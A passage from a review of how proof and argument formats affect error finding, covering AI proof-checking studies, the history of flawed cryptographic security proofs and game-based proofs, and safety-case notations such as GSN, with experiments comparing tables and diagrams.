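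This is the best evidence in these studies that the written form itself matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of form. The model that read everything in one go had both the original proof and the rewritten one, and another call to the model had already worked through the argument to write the second version. Any second account of a proof, even an ordinary paraphrase, might help a reviewer. Giving the model a prose paraphrase of the same length would show how much of the benefit comes from the modules.

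In the final stage of the full method, which Barkallah and colleagues call the calibrator, the model compares each objection with the original proof and decides whether it is a genuine error. Without this stage, the method did worse than ordinary holistic review (bottom row of the table), which suggests that a list of objections should be checked before it is relied on.

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) center their method on this stage in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*. A proposer searches for possible errors in the whole proof and in smaller and smaller pieces of it. A validator takes one proposed error at a time and decides whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. Both always receive the complete proof, because checking a piece in isolation can raise an objection that the rest of the proof answers.

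The same model was much better at judging a specific objection than a whole solution. On research-level proofs, it scored 0.90 on objections and 0.68 on whole solutions, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Nie and colleagues also added their validator to Pseudo-Formalization. When they allowed the system to reject 5% of correct solutions, the validator raised the share of flawed solutions it rejected from 89.6% to 94.4%. When they allowed no false rejections, the validator raised that share from zero to 92.6%. They set the cut-offs using the test solutions, so these figures are somewhat inflated, but they are consistent with the calibrator result. Reviewing each objection can prevent most of the damage from false alarms.

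### Errors that rewriting adds or repairs

A reviewer who checks a rewritten proof is checking a different document from the one the author wrote. The rewriter may have added errors, repaired them, or both.

Rephrasing a proof fairly often adds mistakes. To train a small proof checker, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProofVerifier*, had AI models rephrase reference solutions to competition problems, which should have been correct. They kept 7,219 rephrased proofs, each with five AI verdicts that agreed, and 825 of these proofs (11%) were judged wrong. In spot checks covering most batches of the proofs, people agreed with 22 of 27 verdicts that a proof was wrong. The new mistakes were often subtle and surrounded by long stretches of correct reasoning, which makes them the hardest kind to find. The models that did the rephrasing date from 2025, and newer ones probably do better.

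Yang and colleagues also tested how changes of style affect their checker's accuracy. They had Gemini 3 Pro rewrite their test proofs in the style of a mathematics forum, a textbook and a research article, keeping the logical structure. The table shows how often the checker and the untrained model it was built from judged the proofs correctly.

| Style of the proof | Untrained model | Trained checker |
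|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.6% | 76.8% |
| Forum | 56.7% | 58.2% |
| Textbook | 65.2% | 68.5% |
| Research article | 65.0% | 67.5% |

About 59% of the original test proofs are correct, so a reviewer who approved everything would have done as well as the trained checker did on the forum versions. Forum proofs are short and assume that readers know a lot. This terseness may have hidden errors, or the checker may have rejected correct proofs because they skipped steps. The rewriting may also have changed which proofs were correct, making some labels wrong. Accuracy alone can't separate these explanations. But the checker also did worse on the detailed textbook versions than on the originals, so terseness alone is unlikely to explain the drop in accuracy, and the rewriting itself seems to have caused some of it.

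Barkallah and colleagues take precautions against both kinds of change. They instruct the rewriting model not to fix, strengthen or reorganize the argument beyond what the format needs. Another model call then compares the rewritten version with the original, checking for stronger or weaker claims, missing or added arguments, and symbols that have changed meaning. If it finds a discrepancy, the rewriting model tries again, up to three attempts in all. Dropping this comparison made the results only slightly worse and cut the cost by about a quarter.

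An error that the rewriter adds is easier to deal with than one it repairs. The added error leads to an objection, which the calibrator can discard after checking the original and seeing that the author never wrote the offending step. When the rewriter repairs an error, there is nothing to object to. For example, if it repaired the reward proof in the same way as the Lean version, by limiting the error in every state, every module would be valid. If the faithfulness check also missed the change, the calibrator would receive an empty list and could catch the mistake in the original only by reading that whole proof, which is the ordinary holistic review that the rewriting was supposed to improve on.

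An author who writes a proof in modules from the start avoids the errors that translating it later could introduce. Barkallah and colleagues suggest training AI systems to write their proofs this way. Writing a formal alignment proposal this way would also settle which version the author is defending.

### Instructions

The wording of the reviewer's instructions can affect the results as much as the proof's layout does. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) gave six models olympiad-level proofs that human experts had already graded, and compared three sets of instructions: one that was open-ended, one that used a grading scheme, and one that required a strict check of every step.

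With the strict instructions, most models accepted almost no flawed proofs but also rejected many correct ones. For GPT-5.2, the average of the rates at which it accepted correct proofs and rejected flawed ones fell by 27.3 percentage points. Naik and colleagues suspect that a model working step by step doesn't notice when a later part of the proof resolves an apparent problem in an earlier one.

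With open-ended instructions, the models made the opposite mistake. Some repeated the flawed reasoning and approved it. Others invented a missing argument and approved the proof as if the author had included that argument, much as a human referee fills a gap without noticing. One set of instructions used this habit by telling the model to repair the proof and to reject it if it needed any repair. A human reviewer of the reward proof could do the same. She would have to change the assumption to make the third bracket work, so she would know that the proof is wrong as written.

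Naik and colleagues had an AI agent write 12 sets of instructions, each aimed at a different kind of fault. Together, these led a fairly small model to all but a handful of 140 errors, while the most skeptical set alone found only 108. Some of the 12 also rejected up to 37% of correct proofs, so the researchers built a separate panel for everyday use, which makes 12 calls and accepts a proof if at least eight of them approve it.

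Zubeldia and colleagues tested how instructions affect error detection in whole papers. They ran Claude Code, an AI agent that can write and run programs, with the same model and tools but two different prompts. With a one-sentence request for a referee report, it found 29% of the planted errors in astrophysics papers and 34% in machine learning papers. With detailed instructions, it found 61% and 73%. On the astrophysics papers, the agent wrote and ran 21 substantial programs to check numbers and formulas when it had detailed instructions, and none when it had the short request.

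These gains of 32 and 39 percentage points are about three times the 12-point gap in the Theoria experiment, where the judges' instructions differed along with the format. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but experimenters measuring the effect of a format should keep the instructions the same.

### How many errors AI reviewers miss

Detection rates vary too much for a single figure to be useful. In tests by Zubeldia and colleagues, three leading models given the same one-sentence request found 61%, 37% and 12% of the errors planted in astrophysics papers. The best result was 81%, which GPT-5.5 achieved on machine learning papers when given detailed instructions. It caught 91% of the errors planted in the mathematics of those papers. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the rates are probably higher now.

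Objections to the mathematics were the main source of false alarms in these tests. They were wrong 30% of the time on the unaltered astrophysics papers and 67% on the machine learning ones, compared with 3% for objections about general matters such as inconsistencies in the text. Software decided which mathematical objections were false, so these percentages may be slightly off, but not by enough to explain the difference.

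Strong models have found errors in real research proofs that others had overlooked. Nie and colleagues used their method, with leading commercial models, on 11 OpenAI preprints that each solve a central problem in some area of mathematics. The method found mistakes in all 11, and human experts confirmed them. The main conclusions still held after the mistakes were corrected. Nobody knows how many mistakes the method missed, because there is no complete list of the errors in these papers.

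Errors of reasoning seem harder for AI reviewers to report than wrong numbers or formulas. In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) tested several systems on 115 papers, each with one planted logical error that altered a finding, result or conclusion. Their own system, built on a small model, reported 27% of the errors, and the best of the others, which used a much larger model, reported 21%. The systems were writing general reviews, and an error counted as found only if the review listed it as a weakness, so the low rates partly reflect which problems the systems included in their reviews.

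Fang and colleagues' system keeps a log of the paper's claims, its open questions and the evidence it finds as it reads. In some cases the log included the planted error but the final review omitted it. The miss formula has no term for these omissions, because it counts an error as caught once the reviewer has noticed it. A developer who uses an AI reviewer on a safety argument should therefore ask for the log as well as the review.

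## How cryptographers changed the way they write security proofs

Cryptographers have some experience of writing proofs in a stricter format from the start. Since the 1980s, they have published proofs that their schemes withstand attack. Around 2004, some began to promote a more regular way to write them, partly because the old proofs had become too hard to check. These proofs have to hold against an attacker who looks for anything the author overlooked.

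### Security reductions

To show that an encryption scheme is secure, cryptographers prove that any program that breaks it could be used to solve a mathematical problem that seems intractable, such as undoing the RSA function without the secret key. This argument, called a security reduction, shows that the scheme is safe as long as the problem is hard. Nobody knows how to prove that a practical scheme is unbreakable without such an assumption.

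The reduction is a program, a solver that runs the attacker as a subroutine. For the attacker to be useful, the solver has to imitate the scheme convincingly. This is difficult because the solver has no secret key, yet in the strongest standard test the attacker may request the decryption of any ciphertext except the one it is trying to break. The solver has to fake these decryptions, and the proof has to show that the fakes almost never differ from the real ones.

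### The missing step in OAEP

In 1994, Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published OAEP, a way of preparing a message before encrypting it with RSA or a similar function. It became the industry standard for RSA encryption, partly because people believed it had a security proof. According to Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, nobody noticed a gap in that proof for seven years. Victor Shoup, in *OAEP Reconsidered*, showed where the gap is and that no standard reduction can fill it.

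OAEP mixes the message x with a random number r, using two hash functions, G and H:

s = G(r) ⊕ (x followed by zeros)

t = H(s) ⊕ r

ciphertext = f(s, t)

Here ⊕ combines two bit strings so that combining with the same string twice restores the original, and only the holder of the secret key can undo the function f. The receiver undoes f, recovers r, and rejects the ciphertext unless the zeros reappear. The proof treats G and H as tables of random values that anyone can consult one entry at a time.

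The solver fakes decryption by watching the tables. If nobody has looked up G(r) for the r inside a ciphertext, the zeros will almost certainly fail to reappear, so the solver can safely reject it. The solver can see the attacker's lookups of G, but not the lookup the scheme made at a secret value, r\*, when it produced the target ciphertext. If the solver could see r\*, it would already know part of the answer it is supposed to get from the attacker. An attacker may be able to build a new ciphertext that contains the same r\* without looking up G(r\*). The real receiver would accept this ciphertext, but the solver rejects it.

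Shoup writes S_G for the values the attacker looked up and S\*_G for the same set with r\* added. The flawed argument shows that a solver with S\*_G can fake decryption, but then uses a solver that has only S_G. He considers the failure to distinguish the two sets the central flaw in the reasoning. The bare E in the reward proof is the same kind of mistake, since one symbol stands for two different averages. But Shoup introduces the asterisk to explain the gap and doesn't say whether it helped him find it.

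The original papers were also unclear about what they had proved. The 1994 paper proves that OAEP has a property called plaintext awareness, and asserts without proof that this gives security against attackers who can request decryptions. It doesn't say whether attackers can keep requesting them after seeing the target ciphertext. The assertion is easy to prove if they can't, but the proof is missing for the case that matters in practice, where they can. A 1998 paper then redefined "plaintext awareness", proved that the new property is enough for full security, and stated that OAEP is plaintext aware, without saying in which sense. A reader who didn't notice the new definition would think OAEP had been proved fully secure. Shoup calls the two properties PA1 and PA2, and the separate names make it obvious that nobody had proved either that OAEP has PA2 or that PA1 is enough for full security.

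Luckily for the standard, OAEP turned out to be secure when used with RSA, but the proof depends on special algebraic properties of RSA that appear nowhere in the original argument.

### Proofs as sequences of games

Shoup also designed a variant, OAEP+, and wrote its proof as a series of small changes to the attack. Shoup (2004) explains this method in a tutorial, *Sequences of Games*. Without this method, he writes, some security proofs become so messy and subtle that they are nearly impossible to verify. Bellare and Rogaway developed a stricter version at the same time, which they present as a general method in *The Security of Triple Encryption and a Framework for Code-Based Game-Playing Proofs*.

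The author starts by writing the attack as a short program, called a game. Take a simple scheme that encrypts a message by picking a random number r, using a secret key K to compute a pad F(K, r), and combining the pad with the message. The attacker submits pairs of messages, receives an encryption of the first or the second message of each pair, and has to guess which. Game 0 is:

```
choose a random key K and a random bit b
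for each pair of messages (m0, m1) from the attacker:
    r ← random 64-bit number
    pad ← F(K, r)
    send back r and pad ⊕ m_b
the attacker wins if she guesses b
```

An attacker can win the game half the time by tossing a coin, so the scheme is secure if no feasible attacker does noticeably better. The proof changes only the fourth line of the game.

| Game | Fourth line | Largest change in the attacker's chance of winning |
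|---|---|---|
| 0 | pad ← F(K, r) | |
| 1 | pad ← R(r), where R is a table of random strings | 0.000000001 |
| 2 | pad ← a new random string | 0.00000003 |

The first number is an assumption about F. If the attacker won Game 0 noticeably more often than Game 1, we could tell F from a random table by running her and checking whether she wins. Suppose no feasible test can tell the two apart with an advantage above one in a billion.

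The second number comes from counting pairs of messages. Games 1 and 2 are identical unless some r comes up twice, in which case the table returns an old pad. About a million messages (2²⁰) form about 2³⁹ pairs, and each pair shares the same r with probability 1/2⁶⁴, so the chance of any repeat is at most 1/2²⁵, or about 0.00000003. The last step uses a short lemma, which Shoup considers trivial but worth naming: if two games differ only when some event happens, the chances of winning them differ by at most the probability of that event.

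In Game 2, every pad is new and random, so the attacker's view contains no information about b and she wins exactly half the time. She therefore wins Game 0 with probability at most 0.500000031.

An author writing in prose might argue that F looks random, so every pad is random and hides its message. This argument overlooks the case in which r repeats. In the game version, the author has to replace R(r) with a new random string on a separate line, where a reviewer can check when the two differ. Theoria's judges check each change between two states in much the same way.

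Bellare and Rogaway go further and require the program itself to record the exceptional event. Games 1 and 2 would both begin by choosing a new random pad and then contain:

```
if r has come up before:
    bad ← true
    pad ← the earlier pad for r        (Game 1 only)
```

A reviewer can now compare the programs' text to confirm that they match everywhere except after "bad ← true". The only probability left to work out is that of reaching that line. Shoup doesn't require such a flag and treats games as probability spaces instead of programs. He thinks the choice between the two styles is mainly a matter of taste.

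Numbered games also make some slips easy to spot. In his proof for the ElGamal encryption scheme, Shoup justifies a claim about Game 1 by describing what happens "in Game 2", but the proof has only Games 0 and 1. The slip is harmless and easy to correct.

Authors and reviewers can still miss subtler mistakes in a long proof when its games are written out as programs. Bellare and Rogaway's main application of their framework was a proof about triple encryption, which applies a cipher three times with three keys. They aimed to show that, for the key and block sizes of the old DES standard, an attacker needs about 2⁷⁸ queries to have a good chance of success, compared with about 2⁵⁵ for single or double encryption. Koblitz and Menezes list this proof among those with known flaws. Peter Gaži and Ueli Maurer found several errors in it in 2009 and repaired them, and the result still held, up to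 a constant factor.

### A proof that readers trusted for 14 years

Rogaway published OCB2 in 2004. It encrypts a message and adds a tag that lets the receiver detect tampering. It had a security proof and became part of an international standard in 2009. *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue, Iwata and colleagues, 2019) describes practical attacks that break both the secrecy of messages and the protection against forgery. Koblitz and Menezes date the discovery of these attacks to 2018.

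OCB2 processes a message in blocks, using a cipher E and a secret mask Δ. The mask depends on the position of the block and on a nonce, a number that the sender uses for only one message. For most blocks, OCB2 applies the mask before and after the cipher. For the last block, it applies the mask only before:

ordinary block: Δ ⊕ E(Δ ⊕ input)

last block: E(Δ ⊕ input)

Rogaway's proof treats both formulas as versions of a single building block, XEX\*. Inoue and colleagues point out that XEX\* is secure only if, roughly, nobody uses both formulas with the same mask, and that OCB2 sometimes violates this restriction.

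A sender never applies both formulas with the same mask, because each block of a message has its own mask. But an attacker can also send messages to the receiver. She first obtains the encryption of a two-block message, in which block 1 is an ordinary block, and then submits a one-block ciphertext with the same nonce. Block 1 is now the last block, so the receiver applies the other formula with the same mask. If she chose the first message suitably, the cipher's input is the same both times, and the two results differ by Δ. She can also work out a valid tag from what she has already seen, so the forgery always succeeds. Slides by Kazuhiko Minematsu, one of the attack's discoverers, explain how to extend it to forge messages of the attacker's choice.

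Minematsu locates the flaw in the proof's hybrid argument, the step that replaces the real building block with an ideal one. If the proof were written as a sequence of games, this step would be a single hop, justified by the theorem about XEX\*. The theorem is correct, but the proof applies it where its conditions don't hold.

Nobody has studied why readers missed this, but the text contains some likely reasons. The conditions belong to the building block, but the violation appears only when somebody combines an encryption with a decryption of a different length, so a reviewer who tested one message at a time would find the conditions satisfied. The single name XEX\* also makes it easy to forget that it covers two formulas. Rogaway had changed details of an earlier version, OCB1, for efficiency and recast the proof in terms of this building block, and those changes introduced the flaw. Dividing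 a proof into modules helps only if somebody checks each module's conditions wherever the proof uses it, as the AI reviewers in Barkallah and colleagues' study had to.

The next version, OCB3, also has a small flaw, which *A weakness in OCB3 used with short nonces* traces to an unstated condition in the security proof. The paper finds that with short nonces the scheme can lose both secrecy and protection against forgery until the user changes the key. Koblitz and Menezes give a simpler example of an unstated condition, in a method for checking many RSA signatures at once by multiplying them together. The method's proof assumes that all the messages are different, but the definition of security doesn't require this. An attacker can make a whole batch pass by adding three copies of an unsigned message and adjusting one of the genuine signatures.

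Koblitz and Menezes also blame the way cryptographers publish. Conference reviewers work to tight deadlines, and authors usually put proofs in an appendix that reviewers are not expected to read. Reviewers who skip the appendix will miss any errors in it, whatever notation the proofs use.

### Letting a machine compare the games

Bellare and Rogaway wrote that many cryptographic proofs had become "essentially unverifiable" and that the field might be approaching "a crisis of rigor". Shai Halevi agreed in 2005 that cryptographers generate more proofs than they "carefully verify". He proposed software for the mundane part of the work. People would still choose the games, and the software would check that two pieces of code give certain variables the same probabilities. Bellare and Rogaway supported the idea and said that the possibility of such tools was one reason they wrote games as code.

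*Computer-aided security proofs for the working cryptographer* (Barthe, Grégoire and colleagues, 2011) quotes both complaints in presenting EasyCrypt, a proof assistant for cryptography. A cryptographer writes the games in EasyCrypt's programming language and states how each pair of games is related, and the software checks the steps. By the time *Computer-Aided Cryptographic Proofs* (Barthe, Crespo and colleagues) appeared, people had used EasyCrypt to verify well-known public-key encryption schemes, among others.

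Formalizing a proof can expose errors in the paper version. A team using EasyCrypt to prove a property of an encryption component with many users found errors in an earlier paper proof, whose authors then corrected it. François Dupressoir, who works on EasyCrypt, describes cryptographic proofs as hard to write and even harder to read. In a talk on electronic voting, he reports that both published attempts to prove a privacy property had a significant gap.

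EasyCrypt shifts much of the burden from the reader to the author. In one recent example, software translated a 54-line proof about a pseudorandom generator into EasyCrypt, and the proof's five hops between games became 48 intermediate games and 74 lemmas. Barbosa, Dupressoir and colleagues (2026) report in *Principles for pRHL Proofs of Cryptographic Protocols* that EasyCrypt has worked for a wide variety of basic components but much less well for protocols, in which several parties exchange messages.

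Koblitz and Menezes doubt that software will solve the problem. They warn that automatic tools can give incorrect or incomplete proofs if the model leaves out an assumption, which is the same kind of error as an unfaithful statement in Lean. They mention TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects most web traffic. It had received several machine-assisted analyses and proofs by hand before Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron found an attack on one of its options in 2019. The attack can mislead a client about whom it is talking to.

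### Correct proofs that mislead

Many of Koblitz and Menezes's criticisms would apply even if every derivation were correct. In one of their examples, Yehuda Lindell gave what he called "a rigorous proof of security" in 2009 for one method of pairing Bluetooth devices. Nine years later, Eli Biham and Lior Neumann published an attack that worked on all Bluetooth implementations.

When two devices pair, each sends the other a point on a curve, and both then display a six-digit number computed partly from those points. If the numbers match, the owner confirms the pairing. In Lindell's proof, the number depends on the whole of both points, written A and B, but in the real protocol it depends only on their x-coordinates. An attacker between the devices can therefore set both y-coordinates to zero without changing the number. In many implementations, this gives both devices a secret key of 0 a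 quarter of the time. Writing each point as a single letter, which is normal in mathematics, hid the difference between the proof and the real protocol, and a reviewer who had only the proof could not have found it.

Their other main complaint is about loose bounds. Suppose a reduction turns an attacker into a solver that takes 2⁴⁰ times as long. If the hard problem needs 2⁸⁰ steps, the proof rules out only attacks that take fewer than 2⁴⁰ steps. An ordinary computer can do that many in minutes, so the theorem is true but gives no useful protection. Shoup acknowledges in his own work that the reductions for OAEP+ are too loose to give a meaningful guarantee for 1024-bit RSA.

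Some notation hides the problem. Under a theorem about one random number generator, each step can safely output O(log log n) bits, where n is a large number that the generator uses. The O means "up to some constant factor", and the theorem doesn't give the factor. Others took this to mean that 9 bits per step is safe when n has 768 bits. When Koblitz and Menezes put these values into an explicit version of the bound, it guaranteed security only against attackers whose running time is less than a huge negative number, and no such attacker exists. An author who worked out the bound for one realistic case would notice this immediately. The game example is a simpler case. With four billion messages (2³²) instead of a million, the bound on the probability of a repeated r rises to one half, and the proof no longer excludes an attacker who always wins.

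Cryptographers have replied that these limits are well known. A reduction depends on an unproved assumption and on a model of what the attacker can do, and its looseness matters, as several of them had said before the dispute began. Oded Goldreich credits rigorous proofs with turning cryptography from an art into a science, as do Jonathan Katz and Yehuda Lindell in their textbook. Without proofs, a designer's only evidence that a scheme is secure is that nobody has broken it yet. Koblitz and Menezes accept that proofs can rule out whole classes of attack and so help testers decide where else to look. They would rather call proofs "arguments", because people outside a specialty tend to accept a "proof" without reading it.

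The reply that experts already know the limits is less convincing for HMAC, a widely used method for authenticating messages. In 2006, Bellare published a reduction for a close relative of HMAC and concluded that, with the hash function SHA-1, it was secure up to about 2⁶⁰ queries. But the reduction relies on a pair of messages that must exist but nobody knows how to find. Koblitz and Menezes argue that the hash function then has to withstand attacks that use similar unfindable information, and calculate that the proof therefore guarantees security for at most 2³⁰ queries, about a billion.

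Bellare answered that this kind of analysis always allows such information, and that he had expected all his readers to know this. That may explain why he didn't state the convention, but a convention that every specialist knows is still a hidden premise for outsiders. Bellare himself seems to have overlooked it, since his own estimate considered only an ordinary attack that guesses the key.

### Whether the new notation reduced errors

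Koblitz and Menezes list ten notable security proofs with flaws, then dozens of others. Bernstein (2019), a cryptographer, hoped that the collection would end the belief that such failures are isolated mistakes. Judging by the publication dates in the list of ten, researchers took two to eleven years to report each flaw, and at least seven years for six of them. Six of the flawed proofs date from 2005 or later, after the main papers on games had appeared.

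The list can't show whether games help. It contains only flawed proofs, so it gives no error rate, and it doesn't identify which of them used games. The main archive for cryptography papers received fewer than four a week in 2002 and about 24 a week in 2018, so the total number of errors could have risen even if errors per proof fell. Authors may also choose games for their most complicated proofs, which would make the format look worse than it is. Koblitz and Menezes believe that quality control hasn't notably improved since the early 2000s, but they don't measure it.

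Supporters of the format have little more evidence. Shoup says that he can hardly imagine writing most of his proofs as clearly without games, and that his students learn the method easily. He is a good judge of clarity, but neither observation shows how many errors a reviewer would catch. Nobody seems to have given one group of cryptographers a flawed proof in prose and another group the same proof written as games.

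Cryptographers have continued to revise the format anyway. In *State Separation for Code-Based Game-Playing Proofs*, Brzuska, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues break large games into packages that call one another, partly to avoid mistakes in long reductions. In *How Hard Can It Be to Formalize a Proof?*, Dupressoir, Hülsing and colleagues (2025) compared this style with Bellare and Rogaway's by formalizing the same security proof in EasyCrypt in each style and in a blend of the two. The style of the definitions affected how complicated the proof became, and they argue that this also holds for detailed proofs on paper. No style was best for every purpose. This is the closest the field has come to a controlled comparison of notations, but it compares how hard the proofs are to write, not how well readers notice errors. All three versions had to pass EasyCrypt's checks, and none contained planted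 errors for readers to find.

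## Diagrams, tables and prose in safety cases

The makers of a railway signal or an aircraft control system have to deal with worn parts, tired operators and software faults all at once, and no single theorem covers them. They argue instead from tests, failure statistics and records of how they worked, and set out the argument and its evidence in a safety case. Safety cases emerged in Britain between the 1950s and the 1980s after several accidents, including a fire at a nuclear reactor, according to a NASA report by Heavner and Holloway (2017), *Assurance Arguments for the Non-graphically-inclined*. Standards for railways and cars now require safety cases, and medical devices increasingly need them, as Hobbs (2015) notes in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*.

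### GSN and CAE

Many safety engineers draw the argument as a diagram. One common notation is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), whose users maintain its definition in SCSC's *GSN Community Standard* (2018) (the SCSC is the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a network of safety engineers). Holloway, in *Safety Case Notations*, explains its main elements:

| Element | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Goal | A claim that the argument has to establish |
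| Strategy | The method for splitting a goal into smaller goals |
| Solution | The evidence for a goal |
| Context | Information that a reader needs to understand another element, such as a definition |
| Assumption | A statement that the author accepts without argument |
| Justification | The reason why a solution is good enough evidence for a goal |

Lines lead from the top goal, usually that the system is acceptably safe, through smaller goals to the solutions at the bottom.

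Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) has only three main elements. Its claims correspond to goals in GSN, and its evidence to solutions. The author uses an argument box between them to explain why the evidence supports the claim. In GSN, the author can give the same explanation in strategies and justifications, but can also omit both and connect a solution directly to a goal.

### One claim in three layouts

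Holloway writes out a small safety argument for a control system in several notations. Part of it concerns integrity levels, which grade how strict a software development process has to be, with level 4 the strictest. In GSN terms, and slightly reworded, the argument about the primary protection system is:

```
GOAL: The software meets the integrity     --- CONTEXT: list of hazards
      level that its hazards require       --- CONTEXT: integrity level guidelines
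        |
GOAL: The primary protection system meets level 4
        |
SOLUTION: Process evidence for level 4
```

As indented text, it becomes:

```
Claim 1.2: The software meets the integrity level that its hazards require
Context 1.2-a: List of hazards
Context 1.2-b: Integrity level guidelines
    Claim 1.2.1: The primary protection system meets level 4
    Evidence 1.2.1: Process evidence for level 4
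```

Holloway also sets it out as a table, like a geometry proof at school:

| Statement | Reason |
|---|---|
| 1. The primary system's hazards require level 4 | List of hazards, integrity level guidelines |
| 2. The primary system meets level 4 | Process evidence for level 4 |
| 3. The primary system meets the level it needs | 1, 2 |

The diagram and the indented text contain the same statements, but the table adds one in its first line, that the hazards require level 4. The other two layouts leave this premise unstated, so the reader has to work it out by looking up the hazards and applying the guidelines. The omission could matter for the secondary protection system, which the full argument puts at level 2. If one of its hazards required level 3, the diagram would still be correct about the level the system meets and the evidence for it, but the table would contain a false statement that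 a reviewer could check.

All three layouts lack an explanation of why the process evidence shows that the developers met level 4, and of why a strict process should make software safe. Heavner and Holloway call this kind of explanation a warrant. A line in a diagram, an indentation or the words "process evidence" in a table can appear where a warrant should be.

Holloway's versions of the larger argument also contain two slips. The prose version claims that all identified hazards "have been identified or sufficiently mitigated", where the first verb should be "eliminated". As written, the claim is true of any identified hazard. In the table, the conclusion that the developers have dealt with all three hazards cites the lines about the second and third but not the first. Software could catch the missing citation by listing lines that no later line uses, but a person has to read the prose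 for meaning to catch the wrong verb.

### Arguments for diagrams and for text

Supporters say that diagrams make arguments easier to build, manage and present. Weaver, Despotou and colleagues, in *Combining Software Evidence*, argue that a structured notation lets developers see why they need each piece of evidence and lets reviewers judge whether the evidence is complete. A reviewer who doubts a test result can follow the diagram's lines upward to see which claims depend on it.

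Holloway replies that many people, including him, find diagrams confusing or unappealing. Lawyers and philosophers, who argue for a living, write almost entirely in prose. He concedes that prose can obscure the structure of an argument, but notes that the clearest safety case in an earlier study he worked on was in prose. He expects text to eventually become the main format, with diagrams supporting it.

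People may prefer a format without being noticeably more accurate with it, as in Siu and colleagues' capture-the-flag experiment.

In their later NASA report, Heavner and Holloway propose two text layouts, without saying which is better. One is a short structured essay for readers who are new to the system. The other is a table with columns for a label, a conclusion and the argument for it, which suits readers who can fill in some of the steps themselves. Both list the conclusions from the top down but argue for them from the bottom up, so that readers see the support for a claim before they have to rely on it. Heavner and Holloway also recommend stating each assumption only once, because repetition can make an argument seem stronger than it is. Their recommendations draw on research into learning and problem solving, not on tests with flawed safety arguments.

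Rewriting an argument in another layout can change it, as the worked example shows. According to one heading, the developers have eliminated all identified hazards, but the text under it reads "eliminated or sufficiently mitigated", and two of the three hazards can still happen. The assumption in the introduction is that the developers have identified all *software* hazards, while in a row of the table it is that they have identified all hazards. A reviewer who read only the headings or only the table would judge a slightly different argument.

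Holloway later designed the Friendly Argument Notation, which is also text. The original report, *The Friendly Argument Notation (FAN)*, allows counter-arguments. The 2023 version separates arguments whose conclusions follow with certainty from those whose conclusions are only likely. It also drops the rule that authors must always state their reasoning, which probably makes arguments quicker to write but means that a missing warrant no longer breaks the rules.

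### How formal a safety case should be

Some computer scientists want authors to write safety arguments in logic so that software can check them. In *Formal Assurance Arguments*, Graydon doubts that this is worthwhile and distinguishes three meanings of "formal": exact rules about which elements can connect, symbols instead of words, or a conclusion that follows from the premises with certainty. GSN is formal in the first sense because it has rules for connecting its elements, but authors choose the wording inside them.

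Graydon surveyed 20 papers that proposed formal safety or security arguments and found no substantial evidence of a benefit from formalization in any of them. Only one paper tried to show that there was a problem for formalization to solve, by citing a review in which Greenwell and colleagues found 45 fallacies in three safety arguments. These included 16 cases of reasons that did not suit the claim and 10 of ambiguous language. None of the seven kinds of fallacy was strictly a matter of logical form, so a proof checker would not necessarily have caught any of them.

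His own example is a short program in the logic language Prolog. It states that banks are next to rivers and that the Desert Bank is a bank, from which Prolog derives that the Desert Bank is next to a river. The logic is valid, but "bank" has two meanings, much as E does in the reward proof.

Formality also has a drawback, which is that managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors may not be able to read logic. The experiments on temporal logic suggest that even trained readers would misunderstand some of it.

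Still, writing an argument more formally might help people find errors that software can't. Safety arguments often take this form: the engineers searched adequately for hazards and dealt with every hazard they found, so they have dealt with all hazards. The conclusion is likely but not certain, since an adequate search can still miss a hazard. An author can make the conclusion follow with certainty by changing the first premise to "the engineers found every hazard". Graydon objects that this only moves the uncertainty, but it moves it into a plain statement that a reviewer can dispute.

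He also imagines an author who asserts, as a logical rule, that software will meet its deadlines if it has passed code review and unit tests. A proof checker would accept the rule as a premise. A human reviewer might notice the error more easily in the written rule than in a diagram that places the two pieces of evidence in boxes under the claim "meets deadlines", though nobody seems to have tested this.

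Rushby (2014) is more favorable to formality in *Mechanized Support for Assurance Case Argumentation*. He thinks a safety case has to support both reasoning and communication, and that for reasoning the argument should come close to the standard of a mathematical proof, even if the evidence is uncertain. According to Graydon, Rushby suggests that reviewers remove an assumption and see where the proof fails, and he admits that the benefits are still a hypothesis. Graydon proposes several experiments to test this. In one, some volunteers would look for every kind of fallacy and others only for the kinds that software can't detect, to measure how much time automatic checking saves.

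### Direct evidence

When Holloway described his notations in 2008, apparently nobody had compared such notations experimentally, and he thought this was because a fair experiment would be very hard to design. There still seems to be no published experiment that gave reviewers the same flawed safety argument in two notations and counted the flaws they found. Hobbs reports an experiment on whether notation influences the structure of a safety case argument, but it concerns how authors write arguments rather than how well reviewers find flaws in them.

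Experience in industry is hard to interpret. BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for safety-critical products, prepared six safety cases between 2010 and 2016 using GSN and a probabilistic notation, and all of them satisfied the auditors. For its 2018 certification, the company used a method that looks for reasons to doubt each claim, and found more than twenty problems it had previously missed. Because the company had also changed how it argued, the result can't show whether the old notation had made problems harder to find.

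### Looking things up in tables and diagrams

The closest large experiments come from security risk assessment, where analysts record which attackers could exploit which weaknesses, and with what consequences. *Model Comprehension for Security Risk Assessment* (Labunets, Massacci and colleagues) gave students the same risks either as a table or as a diagram in CORAS, a notation that uses icons and arrows. The students had 40 minutes to answer 12 questions, such as which assets a hacker could affect. *Graphical vs. Tabular Notations for Risk Models* (Labunets, Massacci and Tedeschi, 2017) repeated the test online with professionals who had an average of nine years of experience, and added a third format, the same diagram with written labels instead of icons.

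Precision and recall here count the items that people listed in their answers, not errors.

| Participants | Format | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 students | Table | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| 69 students | Icon diagram | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 83 students | Table | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 83 students | Icon diagram | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| 61 professionals | Table | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 61 professionals | Labeled diagram | 0.83 | 0.77 |
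| 61 professionals | Icon diagram | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Participants did better with the table every time, especially on recall. This surprised the researchers, some of whom had invented a well-known graphical method. In their earlier studies, participants had consistently rated diagrams as better, though they often performed equally well with text.

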